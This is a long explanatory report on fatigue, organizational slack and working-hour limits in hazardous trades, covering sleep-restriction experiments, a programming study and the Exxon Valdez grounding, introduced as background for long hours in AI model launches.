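# Fatigue, long hours and working-time limits in hazardous work, and the case of AI model launches

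## What fatigue is, what slack is, and how working hours are limited

Safety researchers and regulators use "fatigue" to mean a reduced ability to perform that comes from lost sleep, long wakefulness, work during the body's night or prolonged work. It matters most in jobs where someone has to notice a problem and correct it in time, such as flying an airliner, driving a truck or looking after patients overnight. Governments and professional bodies have limited working hours in some of these trades for over a century, and researchers have studied the effects of the limits. More recently, press reports have described very long working weeks in the artificial intelligence industry before the release of a new model. It is not yet known whether the engineers and safety testers there become as fatigued as a pilot at the end of a long night, and the older trades are the best place to start looking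 for an answer.

Fatigue is a state of a person, while slack is the spare people, hours and money that an organization has beyond what its planned work needs. Limits on working hours are meant to reduce fatigue by changing the roster, and much of the dispute over them is about how loosely fatigue is connected to the roster.

### Four sources of fatigue

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, defines fatigue as a physiological state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by sleep loss, extended wakefulness, the phase of the body clock or workload. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review, notes that this definition combines two states that some researchers distinguish. Sleepiness comes mainly from lost sleep, time awake and a disrupted body clock, while mental fatigue comes mainly from long, mentally demanding tasks. Each adds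 to the harm the other does, but the remedies differ. Half an hour away from the screen may relieve mental fatigue, but it doesn't make up for a missed night's sleep.

The simplest source of fatigue is time awake. The pressure to sleep rises from the moment a person wakes, and attention suffers measurably after a single night without sleep. Sleep debt, the shortfall from successive short nights, builds more gradually. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) reports that several days of restricted sleep can impair thinking about as much as one or two days with none. One night of good sleep can restore performance after an all-nighter, but people who have slept too little for a week or so need several nights. A worker may therefore still be far from rested after a single day off following a heavy fortnight.

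Time of day matters because the body clock makes alertness lowest in the hours before dawn (the circadian low), when even people with no sleep debt perform worse. The remaining source of fatigue is time on task, the hours spent working, and its effect depends heavily on the kind of work. According to *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, which deals with cancer specialists' case meetings, a mentally demanding task can tire people quickly, monotony adds to the fatigue, and pauses allow some recovery.

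*The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* tested three of these at once in a driving simulator. Drivers spent more time outside a set safe zone as they lost more sleep. They also did worse at 09:00, which the paper places near the low point of the body clock, than at 17:00. Time on task made no significant difference on that measure, though it might have with a different task or a longer drive. The results show why hours worked are a weak guide to how fatigued someone is.

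The sources of fatigue can add up on a night shift. *The Impact of Shift Work on Sleep, Alertness and Performance*, a paper on healthcare workers, notes that people starting a run of nights often get up at the normal time and stay up all day before the first one. Suppose a nurse wakes at 07:00 and starts a 12-hour shift at 19:00. At 05:00 she has been awake for 22 hours, has worked for ten of them, and is close to her circadian low. A colleague who wakes at 06:00 and starts a shift of the same length at 07:00 finishes at 19:00, after 13 hours awake.

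### Burnout, stress and time pressure

People who complain about long hours often say they are burned out, but burnout is different from fatigue. The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress, with exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job and a sense of getting little done. The exhaustion overlaps with fatigue, but time scale helps to separate the two. *Adaptation and validation for Chilean Spanish of the checklist individual strength*, a paper on a fatigue questionnaire, distinguishes acute fatigue, which lasts up to a month and goes away with rest, from chronic fatigue, which lasts six months or more and which ordinary rest does not relieve. A disillusioned engineer who sleeps eight hours a night may react as fast as anyone, while a trainee surgeon who loves the work may be barely safe to drive home after 24 hours of it. So if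 half the staff report burnout in a survey, that is a reason to worry about them, but it is poor evidence of how alert they are.

Stress and time pressure can also occur without fatigue. A well-rested team with a deadline tomorrow may skip a check because there is no time for it. Shorter hours would not help that team. A limit on hours reduces fatigue but increases time pressure unless the employer also adds people, cuts some of the work or moves the deadline.

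The distinction also matters when reading an accident report. A lapse, which is a missed or very slow response to a signal, is the classic sign of sleepiness, but Kayser and colleagues point out that high mental load, boredom and mind-wandering produce lapses too. A missed alarm is therefore not enough to show that an operator was fatigued. An investigator needs separate evidence about his sleep, his hours awake and the time of day.

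### Slack, and why rested people count as part of it

The idea of organizational slack comes from Richard Cyert and James March. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, each of whom must receive enough to stay in it. Slack is the difference between the resources the company has and the payments it must make to hold the coalition together. *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* (Sigerstad, 2004) recounts that Cyert and March also thought slack steadied a company by providing emergency resources in bad times. L. J. Bourgeois (1981) put the most emphasis on this role. Hospital researchers still quote his description of slack as a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adapt to pressure.

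Researchers have studied cash reserves more than any other form of slack, but staff also count. *Cut them some slack* (van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual classification to Dutch hospitals. In this classification, cash reserves are "unabsorbed" slack and the capacity to borrow is "potential" slack. Staff and staff time beyond operational needs are "absorbed" slack, because they are already part of daily operations and take some effort to free up. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* (Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues, 2023) lists workers on standby and generous time margins as forms of slack. *Time for change in implementation research and practice* argues that in health care, the slack required for new or changed work must often be staff time.

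For example, three people might run a monitoring desk around the clock from Monday to Friday in eight-hour shifts, each working 40 hours. Every shift is covered and nobody is overworked, but the team has no slack. If one of them falls ill, the other two have to work 12-hour shifts, which comes to 60 hours each that week. If another falls ill, the desk closes. Adding a fourth person creates slack only if her usual work can wait. She can then take the shifts of the first person to fall ill, and everyone else stays at 40 hours.

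This is why it makes sense to count only the people who are rested. Suppose all three were already working 60 hours each, on the desk and on other things, because a deadline was near. The team would look fully staffed, but it would have no spare hours left to absorb an illness. If one person fell ill, the other two would have to cover 180 hours of planned work, or 90 hours each, and they would start with a sleep debt.

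In a 1993 study of reliability based on the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, Paul Schulman extended the concept of slack beyond spare resources. He described "conceptual slack", in which people in the same organization hold different views of how the plant works and what might be going wrong, so that somebody questions a mistaken diagnosis. Fatigue probably erodes this kind of slack too. Kayser and colleagues report that sleep loss harms flexible thinking more than it harms logical, rule-based tasks, and makes people worse at catching and correcting errors. A tired reviewer may still work through a checklist but miss that it does not fit the case.

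Slack costs money, and organizations under pressure tend to cut it. *To Uncertainty and Beyond*, a study of hospitals after the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how years of efficiency reforms had "removed the air" from their systems. There are also reasonable arguments against holding much slack. Marczyk and colleagues note that extra layers of protection can make workers complacent, and that spare capacity can hide waste. For example, one hospital ward no longer needed its second drug-dispensing cabinet once it evened out demand over the day.

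The Dutch data fit a middle position. Across 342 hospital-years from 2017 to 2021, van de Baan and colleagues found a U-shaped relation between staffing and turnover, with higher turnover where staffing per patient day was either very low or very high. Hospitals with more financial reserves and borrowing capacity had a smaller rise in absenteeism during the pandemic. These are correlations, and the staffing measure counts working hours per patient day, not how rested staff were. The findings support the general claim that buffers help a workforce through a shock, but they don't establish how many rested people a safety-critical team needs, and nobody seems to have a general formula for that.

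*On the Edge*, a paper on resources and safety, observes that accident investigations concentrate on operators' lapses and give less attention to the supply and use of resources, which lie further back in the chain of causes. Investigators may establish that an operator was exhausted without asking why nobody was there to relieve him.

### The forms an hours limit can take

In the United States, limits began on the railways with the Hours of Service Act of 1907, which capped a train crew's continuous duty at 16 hours. The Interstate Commerce Commission issued its first limits for truck drivers in the late 1930s, under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935.

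Most rules since then combine a few basic limits. They can cap the duty period, which runs from reporting for work to release and includes waiting, and they can cap hours in a single week or on average over several weeks. They can also require a minimum rest between shifts, which limits the length of the shift too. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* explains that the European Union's 11 hours of daily rest in effect limit a shift to 13 hours. Finally, rules can restrict night work. *How to schedule night shift work* gives the recommendations of 15 shift-work researchers who met in 2020. They recommended at most three nights in a row, shifts of no more than nine hours, and at least 11 hours between shifts, based on evidence they described as limited.

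The table below applies typical values of each form to the monitoring desk in the week when two people cover it in 12-hour shifts, one of them working five nights in a row.

| Form of limit | What it controls | What it misses | The two-person week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty period of at most 13 hours | Time on task, and part of the time awake | Hours awake before work, time of day, earlier short nights | Legal (12 hours) |
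| At most 48 hours in any week | The build-up of sleep debt, roughly | A single very long shift, night work | Illegal (60 hours) |
| At most 48 hours on average over 17 weeks | Long-run workload | A run of heavy weeks that lighter ones offset | Legal |
| At least 11 hours between shifts | The daily chance to sleep | Commuting, family duties, poor sleep by day | Legal (12 hours) |
| At most three nights in a row, nine hours each | Work at the circadian low | Long day shifts, overwork by day | Illegal |

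The averaged cap is the form of limit that allows a burst of work before a deadline. The EU's 48-hour limit is an average, normally taken over up to four months, or about 17 weeks. An employee could work 60 hours a week for six weeks in a row and 40 hours a week for the other eleven, and still average about 47. Employers have good reason to want this flexibility, since demand is uneven in most trades. But sleep debt builds up over days, so a quiet month in spring doesn't help someone in their fifth straight week of long hours in autumn.

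A drawback of limiting shift length is that it creates more handoffs, in which one person passes responsibility to the next. The monitoring desk has three a day with eight-hour shifts and two with 12-hour shifts. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* lists fewer handoffs and more days off as advantages of 12-hour shifts, but also cites a review that estimated the risk of incidents at about double that of eight-hour shifts. Whether the benefit of fewer handoffs outweighs the added risk probably depends on how much information is lost in a handoff, which differs between a control room and a hospital ward.

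Even under a well-chosen cap on shift length, fatigue can vary a lot. *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration* found that ambulance crews' fatigue depended on the time of day when a shift began and ended. In 24-hour shifts, fatigue also rose with the number of patients, and naps on duty reduced it, so two crews on identical shifts can finish with very different levels of fatigue.

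### Fixed limits and fatigue risk management

Observations of this kind led aviation to develop an alternative. ICAO's *Fatigue Management Approaches* sets out two methods. Under the prescriptive method, an airline keeps within the state's duty limits and manages fatigue through its ordinary safety procedures. Under the performance-based method, it runs a fatigue risk management system that the state has approved. It collects data on its crews, for instance from sleep diaries, wrist-worn activity monitors and pilots' own reports. It then looks for the rosters on which fatigue clusters, changes them, and measures again to see whether that worked.

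NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, argues for this approach on the grounds that a fixed limit is a single line of defense, which treats everything inside it as safe and everything outside it as unsafe, whatever the route or the crew. A risk management system has several layers and can detect hazards in a roster that complies with the limits. The argument is also made outside aviation. *Occupational and Driving Challenges Within Sleep Medicine* warns that relying on hours rules can let sleepiness go undetected, and cites Britain's Health and Safety Executive as saying that complying with the working-time regulations does not in itself mean an employer has managed the risk of fatigue. The Australian Medical Association gives hospital doctors a risk assessment guide instead of absolute limits.

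One large advantage of fixed limits, though, is that an inspector can check them with a clock and a logbook. A risk management system depends on measurements that the employer makes or commissions, and the employer wants the hours. It also depends on workers' reports about themselves, and people who have slept too little for several nights tend to underrate how impaired they are. Even willing airlines find such a system hard to run. According to African Pilot's *ICAO pushes for stronger fatigue management in aviation*, many operators and regulators struggle to quantify fatigue risk and interpret the data, and ICAO wants to revise its main manual to give more practical help. IATA, ICAO and IFALPA's *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators*, a joint manual from the airlines' association, the UN agency and the pilots' federation, covers both methods.

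Both also need slack. If the data show that the person at the monitoring desk at 04:00 on a fifth consecutive night is missing signals, the remedy is to send that person home, which is possible only if someone rested can take over.

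## Laboratory experiments on lost sleep and performance

The effects of lost sleep are hard to isolate in a workplace, because the people who sleep least often also have the heaviest workload, the worst shifts or the closest deadline. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who sleeps and for how long, ban coffee, and give everyone the same tests at the same hours. But the tests are artificial, and the most widely used one is deliberately dull.

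### The vigilance test

The psychomotor vigilance test measures how reliably someone responds to a simple signal. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* (Lo, Ang and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version. The participant watches a computer screen for ten minutes. After each random wait of two to ten seconds, a counter starts running, and the participant presses the space bar as quickly as possible. If ten seconds pass without a response, a tone sounds in the participant's earphones. The wait averages about six seconds, so there are roughly 95 signals.

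The main measure is the number of lapses, which are responses that take 500 milliseconds or longer. Rested adults usually respond in about 300 milliseconds. Researchers count lapses because tired people respond almost normally most of the time but sometimes drift into a microsleep, a very brief sleep-like state, and miss a signal. Their typical response time can therefore look healthy even when they have just failed to respond for three seconds. The test also takes almost no skill, so people improve little with practice, and researchers can repeat it for weeks without that improvement hiding the decline.

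The half-second cutoff for a lapse is somewhat arbitrary. A response of 510 milliseconds counts the same as one of five seconds, and a response of 490 milliseconds doesn't count. Some researchers therefore also report average speed (the reciprocal of reaction time), which picks up general slowing and gives less weight to very long lapses.

### Two weeks of short nights

The best-known experiment on sleep debt took place at the University of Pennsylvania (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003, *Sleep debt*). Healthy adults spent 20 days in the laboratory and were randomly assigned to three groups. After three nights with eight hours in bed, 13 of them had four hours in bed on each of the next 14 nights, another 13 had six, and nine continued with eight. Everyone got up at 07:30 and took the vigilance test every two hours while awake.

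Lapses increased over the two weeks in both short-sleep groups, more with four hours a night than with six, and people showed no sign of adapting. The researchers compared these groups with volunteers who went three nights without any sleep. By the end, the six-hour group had about as many lapses as those volunteers had after one night without sleep, and the four-hour group had about as many as they had after two. Summaries often apply the two-night figure to both groups, which overstates the harm of six-hour nights.

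Time in bed is also longer than time asleep. Brain recordings showed that the six-hour group slept about 5.5 hours a night and the eight-hour group about 6.7. Even the eight-hour group had slightly more lapses by the end, so eight hours in bed may not have been quite enough for some of them.

A statistical model of the results gives a rough way to compare short nights with missed ones. Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours at a stretch. A person with six hours in bed is awake for 18 hours a day, about two hours over the threshold, which adds up to about 30 hours after two weeks. A person who misses a whole night crosses the threshold in the evening and is about 24 hours over it by the following bedtime. With four-hour nights, the total after two weeks is about 58 hours, against 48 after two missed nights. The totals match only roughly,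 but they are close enough to show why two weeks of moderately short nights can do as much harm as one missed night.

Van Dongen and colleagues note that many experiments before 1980 found little harm from weeks of sleeping four to six hours a night, but few of them kept people in the laboratory or made sure they took no caffeine. The sleep researcher Jim Horne argued that a "core" of sleep early in the night is essential and the rest is optional. He first put the core at four to five hours, then raised it to six after evidence emerged of harm at the lower level.

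Researchers still disagree about whether the decline levels off. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Gregory Belenky and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Response speed in the five- and seven-hour groups fell at first and then seemed to settle at a lower level, while the three-hour group kept getting worse. People may partly adapt to mild restriction, or one week may have been too short to show the rest of the decline. Either way, people perform worse on short nights than when rested.

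The newer data from Lo and colleagues come closer to a working pattern because they include a weekend. Fifty-seven teenagers aged 15 to 19, living at a boarding school during the holidays, had either 5 or 6.5 hours in bed for five nights, then nine hours for two recovery nights, then three more short nights. In the first week, lapses per test rose by about 1.8 a day in both groups. In the second week, they rose by 1.9 a day in the 6.5-hour group but by 4.75 a day in the 5-hour group. The second run of five-hour nights therefore did more damage than the first, despite the weekend of long nights between them.

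It's unclear how far this applies to adults. Health authorities recommend at least eight hours for teenagers, so five hours was a severe cut. The data also came from two separate protocols, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in the Pennsylvania experiment. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a free weekend cancels the effect of a heavy week.

### How well people judge their own fatigue

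The Pennsylvania volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness went up quickly in the first few days and then hardly moved, while their lapses kept increasing. The four-hour group did not rate itself clearly sleepier than the six-hour group, although it performed worse. Kayser and colleagues conclude that people on short sleep come to believe it is doing them little harm. This may be because after a week they no longer remember clearly what being rested feels like.

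In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) tested how well a person's rating of their own alertness predicts their performance on the same occasion, which comparing group averages does not show. Seventeen young adults lived for about three weeks in rooms without clocks or daylight, on "days" of nearly 43 hours. The body clock can't follow such a schedule and keeps to a cycle of about 24 hours, so the researchers could separate the effect of time awake from that of the time of day. Eight participants had the normal proportion of sleep, and the other nine had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours.

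Of four predictors of vigilance, a person's own alertness rating was the best single one, but it was still weak. Predictions improved when the researchers added the phase of the body clock, hours awake and accumulated sleep debt. This argues for considering what workers report about themselves, but not relying on it alone. The participants even had an advantage over most workers in judging their alertness, because the vigilance test showed them their reaction time after every response.

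The same experiment may also explain why people misjudge themselves. A few hours after waking, during the body's day, the short-sleep group averaged 297 milliseconds and the normal-sleep group 306. After 20 to 28 hours awake, during the body's night, the short-sleep group averaged 2,614 milliseconds and the normal-sleep group 571. The groups were small and results varied widely between people. But someone with a heavy sleep debt can apparently feel and perform well at midday, decide he is coping, and then do far worse than a rested colleague late that night.

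### Comparisons with alcohol

Campaigners and safety trainers often compare the effects of hours awake to those of alcohol. The comparison goes back to *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, which Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid published in 1997. In one session, their 40 volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours, starting at 08:00. In the other, they drank alcohol every half hour until their average blood alcohol concentration reached 0.10%. In both sessions they regularly did a computer tracking task that tests hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake, their average score had fallen to about what it was at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in Australia and much of Europe. After 24 hours awake, it matched the score at about 0.10%, which is above the legal limit everywhere in the United States.

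Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer extended the comparison in *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance* (2000). Their 39 participants, transport workers and army personnel, took a wider range of tests, once after drinking alcohol and once while kept awake. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did as badly as or worse than they did at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% on some tests. On a few, they responded up to 50% more slowly than at that concentration. After longer without sleep, they did as badly as at the highest alcohol dose, 0.10%.

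"Equivalent to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%" therefore means that a group's average score on a particular test was the same after lost sleep as at that alcohol level. The comparison is useful because most people already accept that nobody should drive or operate machinery at 0.05%. The night-shift nurse in the earlier example, who had been awake for 22 hours at 05:00, falls between the two levels that Dawson and Reid reported.

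The comparison between sleep loss and alcohol holds only for the tests that showed it, because alcohol affects mood, balance and willingness to take risks in its own way. A sleepy person's performance also varies more from moment to moment, with quick responses interrupted by long lapses, so a sleepy person and a drunk person with the same average score may be dangerous in different ways. Time of day matters as well as hours awake. People who get up in the morning reach their 20th hour awake when the body clock is near its low point. Someone who wakes at 18:00 after a good sleep and reaches 17 hours at 11:00 might do better or worse than the comparison suggests. The volunteers had slept normally beforehand, so the figures probably understate the effect of a long day on someone who is already short of sleep.

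### Which tasks suffer most

A tracking task and a vigilance test are reasonable stand-ins for driving, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) is more relevant to office work. It combined 70 articles on healthy adults who went without sleep for up to 48 hours, and sorted the tests into six types, from simple attention to reasoning.

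The effects varied widely by type of task. Lost sleep increased lapses in simple attention the most, by 0.78 standard deviations, so the average sleep-deprived person did worse than roughly 78% of rested people. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small enough to be due to chance, at 0.13 standard deviations, with the average sleep-deprived person doing worse than about 55% of rested people. The effect on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was roughly half a standard deviation. Within each type of task, speed and accuracy suffered about equally, so tired people don't generally seem to protect their accuracy by slowing down.

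There are three competing explanations for this pattern. The first is that sleep loss mainly damages the ability to stay alert, and other abilities suffer because they depend on alertness. The second is that performance suffers more on dull tasks than on interesting ones because tired people have to force themselves to pay attention to the dull ones. The third is that sleep loss also impairs the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning and self-control, separately from its effect on alertness. Lim and Dinges point out that all three could be partly true.

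*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* measured several abilities in the same people, and its results fit the alertness view best. Both repeated short nights and total sleep loss harmed sustained attention more than working memory, and performance fell no more on the harder versions of the memory task than on the easier ones.

The small effect of lost sleep on reasoning offers only limited reassurance about desk work. Reasoning tests mostly pose short, self-contained problems with a right answer. Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision making because the methods differed too much for the results to be averaged sensibly. Their figure for reasoning is therefore little help in judging whether a tired person can decide between a launch and a delay, or notice that a plan has stopped working. Lost sleep impairs learning more clearly. In the pooled studies of *Sleep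 Deprivation and Memory*, losing sleep before learning something reduced later recall by 0.62 standard deviations, while losing it afterwards reduced recall by 0.28. An engineer who reads about a new system after a sleepless night may reason correctly about it but remember less of it the next day.

### Programmers after a night without sleep

Programming draws on most of these abilities at once. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues describe their experiment as the first on sleep loss in software development. Of the 45 final-year computer science students in Italy who took part, 23 agreed to stay awake the night before the task and 22 slept as usual. Starting at 09:00, they all had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, which moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds a syllable. The researchers scored each program with 13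 automatic checks that the students could not see.

Programs by rested students passed an average of 29% of the 13 checks, and programs by sleep-deprived students passed 14%. The sleep-deprived students also did less recorded work in the programming software and kept less closely to the method they had learned, which was to write a test before the code. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that sleep-deprived students spent more of their activity fixing slips such as wrong names.

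A loss of half the quality is far more than the meta-analysis would suggest for reasoning. This may be partly because programming also requires attention and working memory, and a small slip can make a whole program fail. But the experiment has weaknesses that make the size of the effect uncertain. The students chose whether to stay awake, because the university's rules and ethical concerns ruled out random assignment. They were novices, their grade did not depend on the result, and even the rested students failed most of the checks. Half of the sleep-deprived students reported having been awake for 18 hours or less at nine in the morning, which means they had got up at three o'clock the previous afternoon or later.

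Fucci and colleagues gave the sleep-deprived group the vigilance test twice, once when rested and once on the morning of the task. Eight of the 23 improved on at least one score after the night they were supposed to stay awake, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis in case they had slept. Yet the published averages imply that these eight students passed only about 16% of the checks, barely more than the 15 kept in the analysis. Either the eight had slept, and something other than lost sleep made them worse at the task, or they had not, and the vigilance test missed an impairment that was obvious in their code. In both cases, the 50% figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how much one lost night impairs a professional team.

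### Differences between people, and how long recovery takes

Some people cope with lost sleep much better than others, and the difference is fairly stable. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, kept the same adults awake on several occasions and found that those who did badly once tended to do badly again. Lo and colleagues found that teenagers who had more lapses when rested also got worse faster in the first week of short sleep. Age seems to have little effect on lapses, since *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* found that younger and older adults differed only slightly in lapses and mainly in signs of falling asleep.

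These differences complicate any limit on hours, since a shift that is safe for one person may be unsafe for another. They also help long-hours cultures survive, because a manager who copes unusually well with short nights may sincerely believe that everyone can. Letting people select themselves for demanding jobs offers little protection, because those who think they cope well may be poor judges of their own performance.

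Recovery depends on the kind of sleep loss and on what is measured. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010) reports an experiment in which 142 adults had four hours in bed a night for five nights, then one recovery night of zero to ten hours, while 17 others had ten hours in bed every night. More recovery sleep helped, but even ten hours in bed did not bring lapses of attention back to their starting level. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* (2016), Rabat, Gomez-Merino and colleagues restricted 12 men to four hours in bed a night for a week and tested them again during recovery. Sustained attention declined sooner than more complex abilities, such as holding back an automatic response, but it also recovered sooner. A good score on a test of sustained attention after a couple of long nights may therefore not show that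 someone has fully recovered.

Normal-looking sleep does not prove that a person has recovered. In *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, the structure of young adults' sleep returned to normal within one or two eight-hour nights. Van Dongen and colleagues had earlier found that brain-wave signs of sleepiness did not track lapses in attention during their two-week sleep-restriction experiment.

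### From a ten-minute test to motivated work

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that real work differs from pressing a space bar. It is more interesting, people care about the outcome, and they can drink coffee, take a walk or ask a colleague to check something. Researchers have known since the 1950s and 1960s that novelty and motivation can mask the effect of a night without sleep, at least for a while. A three-second lapse is also more dangerous for a driver on a motorway, who may leave the road, than for a programmer, who can usually read the line again.

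Data from ordinary computer use also suggest a smaller effect. Fucci and colleagues summarize a study in which Tim Althoff and colleagues compared sleep records from the wearable devices of more than 31,000 Americans with 75 million keystrokes and clicks on Bing. After a single night of less than six hours, people were up to 4% slower. After two such nights in a row, they took up to six days to return to normal. These people chose when to sleep and when to search, so the very tired may have stayed away from the computer. Typing speed also doesn't measure whether anyone missed something important.

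Laboratory experiments could also understate the problem. Their volunteers are healthy and mostly young, usually arrive rested, and have little else to do. A test lasts ten minutes, while a shift may last 12 hours. Even interesting jobs include dull tasks that matter for safety, such as watching a dashboard at night or reading the 400th line of a log, and tired people do worst on these tasks. Motivation does not fully offset fatigue either, since tired hospital residents make serious errors even though they know that a patient's life may depend on them.

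## Accident investigations: Exxon Valdez, Colgan Air 3407 and others

Accident investigators study fatigue in experienced people doing real work with serious consequences, conditions that no laboratory can copy. But they have to reconstruct afterwards how a pilot or a ship's officer slept, then judge whether lost sleep helped cause the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, is mainly responsible for these investigations in American transport. It issues a formal finding on why an accident happened, known as the probable cause, and often lists contributing factors. Both are judgments, and board members sometimes disagree about them.

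### How an inquiry decides on fatigue

Investigators start by asking whether the person involved was fatigued at the time of the accident. They usually reconstruct the previous 72 hours to find out how long the person slept, how broken the sleep was, how many hours he had been awake, and whether the accident happened when he would normally have been in bed. There is no blood or breath test for fatigue, so the evidence is indirect. It is also easier to prove that someone was awake than that he was asleep. A computer log-in at 03:10 proves that a pilot was awake then, but he could also have been awake during five hours with no log-ins.

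Investigators must next decide whether the errors are consistent with fatigue. Under the standard in NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the report on the Colgan Air crash, the errors must be clear and match the known effects of fatigue, and investigators must consider the evidence for other explanations. The board says these effects include poor judgment of risk and trouble deciding what to do first, as well as the lapses and slow responses seen in laboratories.

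Fatigue is hard to establish as a cause because rested people make the same mistakes. In a 1994 study of 37 major airline accidents that involved crew error, the NTSB found poor monitoring or cross-checking in 31. A finding of fatigue therefore depends heavily on how well investigators can rule out other causes.

The two questions can also be hard to separate. *Effects of Commuting on Pilot Fatigue*, a presentation Rosekind (2010) gave as a member of the board, ranked the indicators of fatigue: performance errors (about 85%), recent work and rest (65%), time of day (62%) and time awake or on task (50%). These appear to be the shares of fatigue cases in which each indicator was present. It is circular to use a pilot's errors as evidence that he was fatigued and then use the fatigue to explain the errors. Findings of fatigue are safest when the sleep history would be alarming even if nothing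 had gone wrong.

### Exxon Valdez: the third mate's last day

On the evening of March 23, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez left the oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, with about 53 million gallons of crude oil. Shortly after midnight it ran onto Bligh Reef and spilled about 10.8 million gallons into Prince William Sound. The third mate, Gregory Cousins, was the only officer on the bridge.

People who looked into the accident agree that Cousins came off watch at about 23:50 the night before, but disagree about how much he slept after that. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), a state inquiry, contrasted Exxon's version with testimony to the NTSB. *The Grounding of Exxon Valdez* (Moore, 1992), a student paper that draws on the NTSB's reports, gives a version between the two.

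| Account | Sleep on March 23 | Condition at the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon Shipping | 01:00 to 07:20 and 13:30 to 17:00, nearly ten hours | Awake for about seven hours |
| Moore, from NTSB reports | 01:00 to 07:20 and a nap from 13:00 to 13:50, just over seven hours | Up since 07:20, apart from the nap |
| Alaska Oil Spill Commission, from NTSB testimony | Uncertain | Awake and generally at work for up to 18 hours |

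The commission's figure of 18 hours means that Cousins got up at about 06:00. That fits his usual morning watch, which began at 05:50, but not sleeping until 07:20. Exxon's version has him napping all afternoon, but witnesses described him working on deck, doing paperwork in his cabin and eating dinner at 16:30. On Moore's account, which seems the most careful of the three, he was up for nearly 17 hours with a short nap. After about that long awake without a nap, Dawson and Reid's volunteers performed as if they had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. Cousins was probably tired, but he had slept the night before.

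### The missed turn

At 23:25 the master, Joseph Hazelwood, told the Coast Guard's traffic center that the ship would probably leave its outbound lane to avoid floating ice. By 23:39 he had ordered a course due south, which took the ship across the inbound lane and toward the reef. At about 23:52 he told Cousins to start turning back once the light on Busby Island was directly off the left side of the ship, and then he left the bridge.

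Cousins took a bearing on the light at 23:55 and marked the ship's position on the chart. He testified that he then ordered the helmsman to put the rudder 10 degrees to the right and telephoned Hazelwood to tell him the turn had begun. The ship had not started to turn, and Moore describes a delay of about six minutes before Cousins and the helmsman reacted. Meanwhile, the lookout reported the Bligh Reef light on the wrong side of the ship. Cousins ordered 20 degrees of rudder and then hard right, but it was too late. The commission puts the grounding at 00:04, although the ship's course recorder shows 00:09.

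*The Grounding of the Exxon Valdez*, a summary of the NTSB's findings by the marine insurer UK P&I Club, shows that the board was cautious about blaming fatigue. The board found the third mate's performance deficient, "probably because of fatigue". It also found that he failed to turn in time, probably because excessive workload and fatigue made him lose track of where the reef was. It was even more cautious about the delay itself, which it attributed to inexperience, fatigue or both.

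Those hedges were reasonable, because there were several other explanations. Cousins had only about 199 days at sea as a third mate. He was doing the work of two officers, since one person should have steered the ship through the gap while another kept fixing its position. He also had to supervise a helmsman with little steering experience. In addition, if the autopilot was on, the helmsman could turn the wheel without moving the rudder, and no alarm would sound. Cousins testified that he had switched the autopilot off, and the course recorder could neither confirm nor refute this. He didn't remember checking the rudder indicator after giving the order. Failing to check is a typical slip for a tired person, but also for someone hurrying to make a phone call.

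### A ship without a rested officer

The board's findings about the crew as a whole were better supported. It found that the ship had no rested deck officer available to take the watch when it left the terminal. The chief mate had worked throughout the loading, from 05:05 to 19:24, and was asleep when the ship ran aground. The second mate was due on the bridge at midnight, but he had also worked long hours that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Series of Errors on Tanker Led to Spill, Panel Is Told*, the third mate, Cousins, testified that he had told the second mate to take his time. This kept Cousins on the bridge past the end of his watch.

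A rule already required an officer taking the watch on leaving port to have had at least six hours off duty in the previous 12. The chief mate, who was on the bridge at departure, is very unlikely to have met this requirement. Cousins may not have met it either. If his morning watch ended at 11:50 as usual and he went back to work at 17:00, he had just over five hours off. The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to enforce the rule.

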